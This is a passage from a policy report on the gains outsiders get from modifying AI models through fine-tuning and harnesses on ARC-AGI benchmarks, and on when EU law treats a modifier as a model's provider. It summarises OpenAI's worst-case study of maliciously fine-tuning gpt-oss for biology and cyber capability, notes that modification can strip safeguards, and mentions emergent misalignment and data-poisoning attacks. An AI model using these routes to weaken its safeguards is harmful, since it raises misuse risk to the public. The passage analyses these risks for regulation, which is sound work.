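| Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science; over 67 on harder maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on people's examples and ratings | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. One estimate at the time put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. At 0.1% of that, fine-tuning would have cost $50,000, which a small company could afford.

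Some of the methods that cost nothing to set up are expensive to run. Someone with one hard maths problem may be willing to pay 200 times as much for an answer, but a company that answers a million customers a day could not afford to.

The largest gains in the survey are the least reliable. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a trend line to the results for Minerva combined with majority voting (submitting the most common of many answers), they got a gain of 1.2 million on one maths test. They said some of these estimates seemed implausibly high. A gain can look enormous simply because extra training compute hardly helps on that test. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 is also less reliable because people judged the model on the same kind of preference that OpenAI had trained it to satisfy. Researchers also tend to report the tests on which their method does best.

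Developers also cannot simply multiply the gains from different methods, because two methods may fix the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues expected each additional method to add less, but they had too little data to check.

Results from newer models gave a lower estimate of the benefit of chain of thought. The first estimate relied on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it is, so chain of thought looked better by comparison.

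The survey shows how much people inside or outside a lab can add to a model after its main training. OpenAI improved its own models to make WebGPT and InstructGPT, and Google did the same with Minerva. Anyone with access to a model could use chain of thought, since it only requires a different prompt. Meta made Toolformer as an outside developer, building on another organization's model.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that a lab should take precautions somewhat before a model's measured abilities become dangerous, since somebody may later find a cheap way to improve it. They also warned that rules aimed at large training runs would miss most of these improvements.

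### An outside harness on ARC-AGI-2

Two years later, Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a harness that combined three labs' models and outscored each model on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. In one puzzle, the shapes look a bit like spaceships with particles near the exhaust, and the rule moves the particles to the nose.

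Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes how the harness works:

1. It asks GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 for up to 29 separate solutions. Some attempts treat the puzzle as text, some as a picture, and some write a program to solve it. If the early attempts agree, the harness stops there to save money.
2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and pick the two answers most likely to be right. They can also put together a new answer from parts of several wrong ones.
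3. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one. The two answers with the most points become the final guesses.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran the harness on puzzles that Land had never seen and announced the result on 3 February 2026. These were the scores on its leaderboard that day:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---:|---:|
| Land's harness | 72.9% | $38.99 |
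| GPT-5.2 Pro, high reasoning | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land's summary gives the 54.0% as Gemini 3 Pro's standalone score, but his table lists it as the score of a harness made by Poetiq and has no score for Gemini 3 Pro alone. GPT-5.2 therefore had the best listed score of the models Land used, and his harness beat it by 20 points at about 20 times the cost.

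Spending more on GPT-5.2 wasn't enough by itself, as the Pro version cost eight times as much per puzzle and scored only 1.3 points higher. Land's explanation is that models often make the same mistake on the hardest puzzles, so he needed attempts that differed. He found that strict instructions on how to reason made the results worse because the attempts became too similar. Slightly distorted pictures worked better than perfect ones, perhaps because the models looked at the shapes instead of reading the pictures square by square.

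In Land's own run on 167 public test grids, the judges' choices were correct on only seven more grids, about 4% of the total, than the most common answers would have been. The variety of attempts therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement.

A lab's own system passed Land's score within days of the announcement, but Land had submitted the harness on 15 December, so he had been ahead for more than seven weeks. He had expected the gap between the harness and the best single model to shrink, even though a better model also improves the harness.

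He released the code and more than seven million lines of records from his public run. Any lab can study them, but a lab that can overtake him so quickly may have little reason to do so. The method could still help the lab's next model in the same way, if somebody pays for 29 attempts at each question.

Land also had little control over the models in his harness. ARC Prize ran the official test in an OpenAI mode that doesn't retain users' data. That mode also turned off tool calls, so GPT-5.2 could write a program but couldn't run it to find and fix errors. With open weights, Land could have kept tool calls by running the models on his own machines, but the models he wanted were closed.

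### The same model in two harnesses

It's hard to tell from Land's result how much any one part of his harness contributed, because he changed many things at once. A simpler comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, which consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the comparison came about after the company's GPT-5.6 Sol played the games badly. Researchers looked at its attempts and found that the official harness discarded its private reasoning after each move. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

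OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the older parts of a long game instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol then scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI ran this test on its own model, but ARC Prize later got a similar result with a newer model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, compares two harnesses on private games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model has to write down whatever it wants to remember. The Provider Adapter uses the features that OpenAI designed for managing Astra's memory, much like the two settings in the earlier test. Here are four of the six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried:

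| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, though at different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores in the two harnesses differed by 36 points, and the better result also cost less. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

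Oddly, Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. One possible explanation, which ARC Prize doesn't offer, is that it put more of its thinking into the notes it could keep.

Since the model was the same, the improvement must have come from the harness. But ARC Prize changed Astra's access to its earlier reasoning and its way of handling long games at the same time, so we can't tell from the result how much each change contributed. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and a harness that helps with them might help much less with messier work.

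The more important limit is that OpenAI developed both the model and the features that produced the difference. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, which the Standard harness prevents. The 36 points therefore don't measure what an outsider could add to a finished product, because some of them are what Astra loses when people run it in a way it wasn't trained for. The reasoning it keeps in the Provider Adapter is also hidden from users, who depend on OpenAI's API to store it. Someone running an open-weight model could store the reasoning without the lab's help.

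People have already confused the effect of the harness with that of the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many stories, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% in a better harness with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard one. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so using it for both models cuts the gap by about 37 points, from 92 to 55.

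One outside developer, Strands Agents, claims that its open-source harness can do just as well. It reports a score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If true, this would be much stronger evidence about what outsiders can add than the Astra result. But Strands Agents is promoting its own product, and somebody else should repeat the test on private games before anyone relies on the number.

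According to ARC Prize (2026), the developer of one prize-winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest said that scores on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard results. That developer had built a harness from a template for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and its best run came with all the extra components turned off. A more complicated harness can give a model more ways to go wrong.

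### What determined outsiders could do with gpt-oss

A lab that publishes weights has to consider developers who want to do harm. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that modifying a model can make it more capable and can also weaken its safeguards, sometimes without the developer meaning to. Testing only the version the lab plans to release can therefore underestimate the risk.

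Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a determined outsider could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study. The researchers played the part of a skilled, well-funded group that could train an existing model further but couldn't build one as good from scratch, and tried to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

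OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which anyone could already download. If the modified gpt-oss was no more capable than those open-weight models, publishing gpt-oss would give a malicious user little that was new.

The modified model was weaker than o3 overall, though the two scored about the same on a set of biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. It was slightly better in biology than the best open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do but would not advance the frontier much, and this contributed to its decision to release the model.

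That is a reasonable way to inform a decision about one release, and better than testing only the safe version. It has several weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training data was limited and their harness was simple. They also didn't give the competing open-weight models the same further training, so those models could have been more dangerous than they looked, which would make gpt-oss's added risk smaller. The tests were noisy and mostly measured harmless skills related to the dangerous ones, and OpenAI was evaluating its own product.

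Comparing a new model with existing ones can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If ten labs each publish a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, the tenth could still be far more dangerous than the first. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues say that labs should consider the total risk as well as the increase.

The later harness results make OpenAI's simple harness look like a bigger weakness than it did in 2025. Land gained 20 points on puzzles without changing any weights, and someone might find an equally good harness for another kind of task. OpenAI's estimate is best read as a minimum for what outsiders could eventually do with gpt-oss.

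Further training itself added surprisingly little to gpt-oss's capability in cybersecurity, but it added more in biology. Wallace and colleagues thought the gain in cybersecurity was small because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, and most of its remaining failures were general ones, such as poor time management.

The 2023 finding has only partly held up. Harnesses can still produce large improvements without any training, at least on puzzles and games. Fine-tuning that uses little compute looks less promising as a way to improve a strong model, because labs now do much of that work before release. For example, OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to use tools, while Meta had to teach GPT-J to use them. Cursor did make a much better coding model out of Kimi K2.5, but by its own estimate it used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, far more than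 1%.

These judgements cover only a few models and tasks. None of the later experiments included a plain model trained with more compute, so their results can't be converted into compute-equivalent gains and compared with the earlier ones. A small lab's model, or one for a neglected language, may still have plenty of room for cheap improvement.

### How far a modified model differs from its parent

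A modified model can differ from the original in more than capability, and a regulator may want to know whether it behaves so differently that it should count as a new model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) is an outside study of how to measure this, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It proposes either comparing the two models directly or predicting how much has changed from facts about the modification.

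The direct comparison they prefer gives each model a level in four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences. Suppose the original has levels of 4, 3, 5 and 2, and the modified model has levels of 4, 4, 5 and 1. It has improved by one level in the second ability and lost one in the fourth, so the distance is:

0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2

An alternative is to take only the largest change, which here is 1. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it accounts for several modifications in a row. If one developer raises an ability by one level and the next raises it by another level, the distances add up to 2. But if the second developer undoes the first one's change, the distances still add up to 2, even though the final model is back where it started.

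A regulator could also compare the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for this:

similarity = (actual agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would be wrong on 4%. They would choose the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, which adds 1.3% and brings the expected agreement to about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, the similarity is (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. Identical answers, given with complete confidence, would score 1. The full version also accounts for the probability each model assigned to the other options.

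The two direct measures, comparing models' abilities and comparing their answers, can give opposite results. If a modified model gets as many questions right as its parent but not the same ones, its abilities would look unchanged while its answers looked quite different. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour comparing abilities because the EU AI Act defines general-purpose models by their broad range of tasks, and because a comparison of answers depends more on which questions the regulator chooses.

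The broad scale could miss some of the most worrying modifications, because a model that had become much better at a few specific tasks might hardly score higher on it. Comparing answers to questions about the particular skill would be more likely to catch these changes. The broad scale also leaves out what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding such tendencies but leave the details for later work.

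Testing every modified model would be slow and expensive, so another option is to use proxies. A developer can report how much money, compute or data went into a modification, or how many weights changed, without running any tests. European guidance uses a compute proxy, with a threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model.

The same amount of compute can have very different effects. LoRA can change a model's behaviour with much less compute than ordinary fine-tuning, and removing a skill is generally easier than adding one. Quantisation changes a model without any training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want researchers to modify several models by different amounts, measure the changes in ability, and find out which proxies predict them. For quantisation, this could mean testing versions at 8, 6 and 4 bits. They set no threshold for either approach because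 they think policymakers should choose it.

Toolformer shows that compute can be a very poor proxy for narrow abilities. Its fine-tuning took less than 0.1% of the original training compute, yet on some tests it had the same effect as multiplying that compute by 20. These measures don't cover harnesses at all. Pacchiardi and colleagues are right not to count prompts, tools or repeated attempts as changes to the model, since the weights stay the same. But a regulator using their approach would see no difference between GPT-5.2 alone and GPT-5.2 in Land's harness.

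Ideally, a lab would work out before release how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change its model, and prepare for the worst case. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. Williams and colleagues agree that upstream developers are unlikely to foresee every modification. Whoever modifies the model can at least test the result, but may know too little about the original to understand what has gone wrong.

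## European law on when a modifier becomes the provider

Under the European Union's AI Act, most duties for a language model fall on its provider, usually the lab that trained it. An outsider who changes the model enough can become the provider of the new version. The Act doesn't say how much change is enough, so the European Commission, which enforces these rules, has set a threshold based on computing power. Very few outside developers come close to it.

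### Who counts as the provider

A model's provider is the person or organisation that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A lab can be a provider even if it gives the model away or is based outside the EU. But a provider has to supply the model in the course of a commercial activity, which probably excludes a student who posts a fine-tune for fun.

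The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a lab that uploads its model to a public repository as the provider, rather than the company running the repository. So Hugging Face doesn't take on Meta's duties by hosting Llama. If several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the work. If a lab clearly excludes the EU from its release and a business builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that business becomes the provider.

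These duties apply only to general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. There are exceptions, such as a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its training took ten times that much compute. Many small models fall below the compute threshold. A model with 406 million weights, the median size among Hugging Face downloads in 2025, would reach it only if trained on about 41 trillion tokens.

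The Act also distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model plus whatever people need to use it, such as a chat window. A company that sold a harness like Johan Land's would be the provider of a system, but wouldn't become the provider of GPT-5.2 or the other models inside it.

### What the provider has to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model starts with the same five duties:

- Write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.
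- Give businesses that build the model into their products the information they need about its abilities and limits.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training data.
- Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

Labs have further duties for the most capable models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm to things like public health or security. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the lab can argue otherwise. The lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. It must also test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

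The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market had until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model, but a lab that has published the model's weights could only stop distributing them.

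The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists changes including later dates for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that make fake nude images. None of the listed changes affects who counts as a model's provider or what that provider must do. The summary also gives two different 2026 dates for the Commission's guidelines, which are dated 18 July 2025. Its description matches the 2025 text, so the 2026 dates are probably mistakes.

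### What open release exempts

A lab that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Commission reasons that published weights already make a model fairly transparent, but reveal little about the data used to train it.

To qualify, the lab must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and usage. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A licence fails, for example, if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. The lab may restrict dangerous uses as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

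To keep the exemption, the lab also can't charge for the model, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. A lab loses the exemption if people can get the model only through its own website and have to look at advertisements there. It can sell optional support, or a premium version with extra features, if the free version remains fully usable.

A model can qualify for the exemption without meeting the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition of open-source AI, which also covers training data.

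The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the level at which the law presumes such risk, so even a fully open licence would not have exempted it. The exemption mainly helps labs with smaller models, and outsiders who modify those models enough to become providers themselves. The Commission wants the same documentation and testing for the strongest open models as for closed ones.

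### Work by the lab and work by outsiders

Labs keep changing their models after the first long training run. The Commission treats all later work by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, however much training it involves and whether it happens before or after release. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date.

An outsider becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test for such a change is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text explicitly applies this test only to outsiders.

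Suppose a lab and an outside company each train the lab's model further on legal documents, using 20% of its original training compute. The lab has to update its documentation, unless the open-source exemption applies, while the company has no duties as a model provider. If each uses 50% instead, the lab still has one model to document, but the company becomes the provider of a new one. The lab keeps its own duties, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that both may have to comply.

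It is sensible to treat the lab and outside developers differently. The lab already has duties towards its model and can extend them to each update. An outsider starts with none, so the law needs some point at which to impose them. But this difference means it matters when somebody is working on the lab's behalf.

### Whether volunteers work on the lab's behalf

The Commission doesn't define "on behalf of". It says that each case depends on its facts and that control over the weights may be an important factor. Its example is fine-tuning through an API, where the customer supplies the data but the lab usually runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission might well decide that the lab made that modification.

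Most unpaid contributors work on their own behalf by this standard. If someone downloads Llama, fine-tunes it and posts the result, Meta hasn't asked for the work and doesn't control the new weights. The developer doesn't become Meta's agent even if Meta learns something useful from the work.

A volunteer could still act for a lab. If a lab ran a contest to improve its model's Swahili, had the entrants train on its servers, and released the winning version under its own name, it would very probably be the provider of that version even if it did not pay the entrants. Payment would be some evidence of who was working for whom, but the guidelines do not require it.

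Outsiders who contribute only a method are in an easier position. DeepSeek read about YaRN and did the training itself, so YaRN's inventors didn't modify DeepSeek's model. When a lab adopts an outside method in this way, it also takes responsibility for the method's effect on its model.

### The one-third line in numbers

The Commission lets providers estimate training compute with the usual formula for large language models:

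compute = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. To find how much text an outsider could use before reaching the line, divide by six and by the number of weights:

1.27 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 405 billion) = 5.2 trillion tokens

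A large fine-tuning project might use a billion tokens, or about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The developer could run 5,200 such projects before reaching the threshold.

The gap in cost is just as large. The Commission assumes in its example that an H100 graphics processor runs at half its peak speed. At that speed and an assumed price of $2 an hour, the billion-token project would cost about $2,700, while reaching the one-third threshold would cost about $14 million.

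Sometimes the original lab hasn't said how much compute it used and an outsider has no way to estimate it. The outsider then uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the numbers are:

| Work on the model | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original training | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 15.6 trillion |
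| One-third line | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 trillion |
| Line if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 trillion |
| A large fine-tuning project | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1 billion |

The fallback can be much stricter for a smaller model. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. An outsider who knows that figure can train the model on up to 5 trillion more tokens without becoming a provider. If the lab keeps its figures secret, the outsider reaches the fallback line after only 79 billion. An outsider can therefore become a provider because of the lab's secrecy, though developers can usually make at least a rough estimate for a well-known model.

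The Commission chose a relative threshold so that developers who work with small models wouldn't be at a disadvantage. Training a small model on a given amount of text takes less compute, but its threshold is lower too. Since the number of weights appears on both sides of the comparison, an outsider who trains the whole model reaches the threshold at a third of the original number of tokens. This gives an oddly high token limit to small models trained on an enormous amount of text. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million weights but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so an outsider could train it on 12 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, more than twice as many as for Llama 3.1 405B.

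### Composer 2 under the rule

Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare case in which an outside developer seems to have modified a model enough to become its provider. Cursor estimates that it used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot used on the base model, Kimi K2.5. That is about nine times the threshold for becoming a provider. Nobody outside the two companies has confirmed the estimate, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the result.

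The Commission's way of counting could reduce Cursor's share. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate the model's attempts at each problem, and some of that might not count. But Cursor would fall below the threshold only if less than about a ninth of its compute counted and all of Moonshot's did.

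Cursor might also argue that Composer 2 is too specialised to be general-purpose, but that argument looks weak. Hacker and Holweg write in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the Commission's draft gave models that can only write code as an example of narrow models. They object that code runs in hospitals, banks and cars, so a model that can write all of it is hardly narrow. The final guidelines treat code as a kind of text and include no coding model among their narrow examples. Composer 2 also started as a general model and probably kept much of that ability.

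If Cursor is the provider, its documentation needs to cover only its own changes and the data it added. The open-source exemption wouldn't apply, because Cursor charges for the model.

Cursor may have the heavier duties too. If Kimi K2.5 accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's total training compute, that total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP as long as Moonshot used more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights for each token, so Moonshot would have reached that amount after about 13 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The law therefore quite likely presumes that Composer 2 has systemic risk, even if it doesn't presume the same of Kimi K2.5. Cursor would then have to test the finished model for serious dangers as well as document what it changed.

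### Changes the line misses

The European Commission says it set a high threshold so that most developers could build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. It expects modifications above the threshold to have used a lot of new data and changed the model in ways the original lab couldn't have foreseen. It concedes that few modifications may be this large today but expects more in future.

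A modification that takes little compute can still change a model significantly. Toolformer showed this for capability, but Hacker and Holweg are more worried about safety. They point to emergent misalignment, in which a little fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways, and to deliberate attacks that use small amounts of poisoned data.

In principle, the Commission could still treat someone as a provider after a modification that used little compute, since the test is whether the model changed significantly, and the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute is only "indicative". But in its answers to common questions, the Commission says that modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third. A small company that read this would reasonably conclude that its modifications would not make it a provider.

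Several developers could also make a large change together while each stays below the threshold. Suppose the original training took 100 units of compute and three developers in turn add 30 each. The final model has had 90% more training compute than the original, but none of the three has crossed the threshold. If the Commission instead measured each developer's work against the model that developer started from, the threshold would rise at every step, and the third could add 53 units without crossing it.

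The draft guidelines dealt with part of this problem. According to Hacker and Holweg, they would have made an outsider a provider if it took a model's combined compute past 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. The final version has no such rule. If a lab trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an outsider adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total passes the systemic-risk threshold, but the outsider's addition equals only 22% of the original compute. The law would presume that the new model has systemic risk, but it isn't clear who would have to deal with that risk.

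Long chains of fine-tunes are uncommon on Hugging Face so far, and hardly any of the models in them could have used a third of the original model's training compute. The missing documentation is a more immediate problem, because it affects ordinary fine-tunes too.

When an outsider's change to a model falls below the Commission's threshold, it is unclear whether anyone has to update the model's documentation. The outsider isn't a provider, and the lab has to describe only its own work and work done on its behalf. The lab may not know about the change. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, says the duties for a modification should be limited to that modification. Hacker and Holweg admit that this could refer only to changes by the original provider, though they think it includes changes by outsiders. If it doesn't, they say, somebody could fine-tune a powerful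 model on hate speech and neither that person nor the lab would have to assess the result. The Commission now accepts that outsiders can become providers, but the model in their hate-speech example would probably still fall far below its threshold.

### Adding a check for consequences

Hacker, a lawyer at European University Viadrina, and Holweg, who studies operations management at Oxford, would keep the one-third compute threshold but add a second test. Anyone who modified a model would also have to consider what could go wrong as a result. They call this consequence scanning and base it on a method engineers use to rate possible failures by how serious, how likely and how easy to notice they are. A developer who found a major new risk would become a provider, however little compute the change took.

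In one of their examples, a model fine-tuned on an organisation's news reports, including crime reports, falsely accuses somebody of misconduct. In their view, the developer should have the ordinary duties of a provider because it could have foreseen this from the data. The heavier duties would apply only if the change significantly affected a systemic risk. Fine-tuning on a manufacturer's machine records would normally bring neither set of duties.

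They would apply the second test even if the weights stay the same. Letting a model look up documents in an ordinary company archive would rarely matter, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might. The test also covers tools and instructions, which a compute threshold can't measure.

It would be a clear improvement for dangers that are obvious from the data or the intended use. It would probably do less about emergent misalignment, even though Hacker and Holweg use that as an argument against relying on compute. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a harmless-looking task has no reason to expect bad behaviour elsewhere, so thinking about the consequences won't reveal it, and somebody has to test the modified model. Hacker and Holweg consider requiring full tests after every modification, but think this would burden small companies too much.

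The legal basis for their proposal is also uncertain. It relies on an analogy with Article 25 of the Act, which covers changes to high-risk systems and does not mention changes to general-purpose models. They acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission could avoid the problem by adding a risk test to its guidelines, which already refer to significant changes in systemic risk.

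### High-risk systems under Article 25

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that choose job applicants, decide who gets credit or act as safety components in medical devices. Under Article 25, somebody else can become the provider of such a system by putting their own name on it, by substantially modifying it, or by changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. None of these depends on training compute.

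A company can therefore become a provider without changing the model's weights. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that connects a general chatbot to a tool for ranking CVs. It takes on the duties for a high-risk system because it has given the chatbot a new purpose. Schnurr thinks it's unclear whether a company also becomes a provider when everyone in the office can use the chatbot and some people in HR ask it to summarise CVs. In a similar case, Hacker and Holweg say that a company becomes a provider as soon as its HR department screens a few applicants with ChatGPT, even if people check the results.

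A modification is substantial if it wasn't part of the plan that the original provider assessed and it either changes the system's purpose or affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the retailer has very likely made a substantial modification. Retraining the system every year on recent applications is less clear-cut, though this could also change how it treats different groups.

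The original provider can influence who becomes responsible later. If its first assessment covers many future updates, its customers can make those changes without a new assessment. If it describes the system narrowly, more of the burden falls on them. Mayer Brown describes a similar incentive in the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026. If a provider advertises a system for almost any use without excluding high-risk ones, the law may classify the system as high-risk from the start.

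The rules are hardest to apply where several systems interact. In Schnurr's hospital example, one program estimates a patient's risk before an operation, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the first program more accurate, but the second was designed around the old estimates and may now miss patients who are getting worse. There may have been no substantial modification to either program, even though the combination has become less safe.

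Schnurr's paper received support from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in keeping these duties narrow, but his examples show real gaps. The Commission was still preparing its guidance on the duties in June 2026. After the July amendment, the rules for uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

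### Liability when a modified model causes harm

The AI Act sets out providers' duties before something goes wrong, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation afterwards. The directive applies to products, including software and AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

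A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes a manufacturer. Product-safety rules may define what counts as substantial. Where they don't, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Fine-tuning a model that gives medical advice on a billion tokens could easily meet both conditions.

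Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to match, so that anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model also becomes its manufacturer. This would be simpler for companies, and it works reasonably well with Hacker and Holweg's own test, which takes risk into account. If the Commission's one-third threshold were used instead, nearly every fine-tuner would avoid liability as a manufacturer. The Commission says its guidelines don't apply to liability law, so a court doesn't have to use that threshold.

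The Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who writes a free tool for running models and posts it on GitHub is therefore not exposed to these claims. If a company builds the tool into a product it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in the tool. This protects many of the volunteers on forums like r/LocalLLaMA, and a person injured by the product can still claim from the company.

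It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a company like Meta. Meta charges nothing for Llama's weights, but it publishes them partly to help its business, and a court might consider that a commercial activity. A court would also have to decide whether weights released under a restrictive licence count as open-source software. If the exclusion doesn't apply, the lab could have to pay for a defect in its original model even after another company has built a product on it.

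A modifier can avoid liability by showing that the defect lies in a part of the product it didn't affect. Someone who replaces a bicycle's brakes can use this defence if the frame then breaks. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so its modifier may have no unaffected part to point to. The best evidence would come from giving the original and modified models the same prompts and comparing how often each one fails. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the base model for this comparison. That is easy with open weights, but a company that has fine-tuned a closed model through an API depends on the lab to keep the original running.

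The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination by itself. A small firm that fine-tunes Llama on a billion tokens of old job applications and sells it as a recruitment tool uses far too little compute to become the provider of a new model. From December 2027 it will have duties as the provider of a high-risk system. But if the tool rejects a qualified applicant because of her sex, she would have to seek compensation under discrimination law, since the Directive doesn't cover the loss of a job opportunity.

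## American law and model licences

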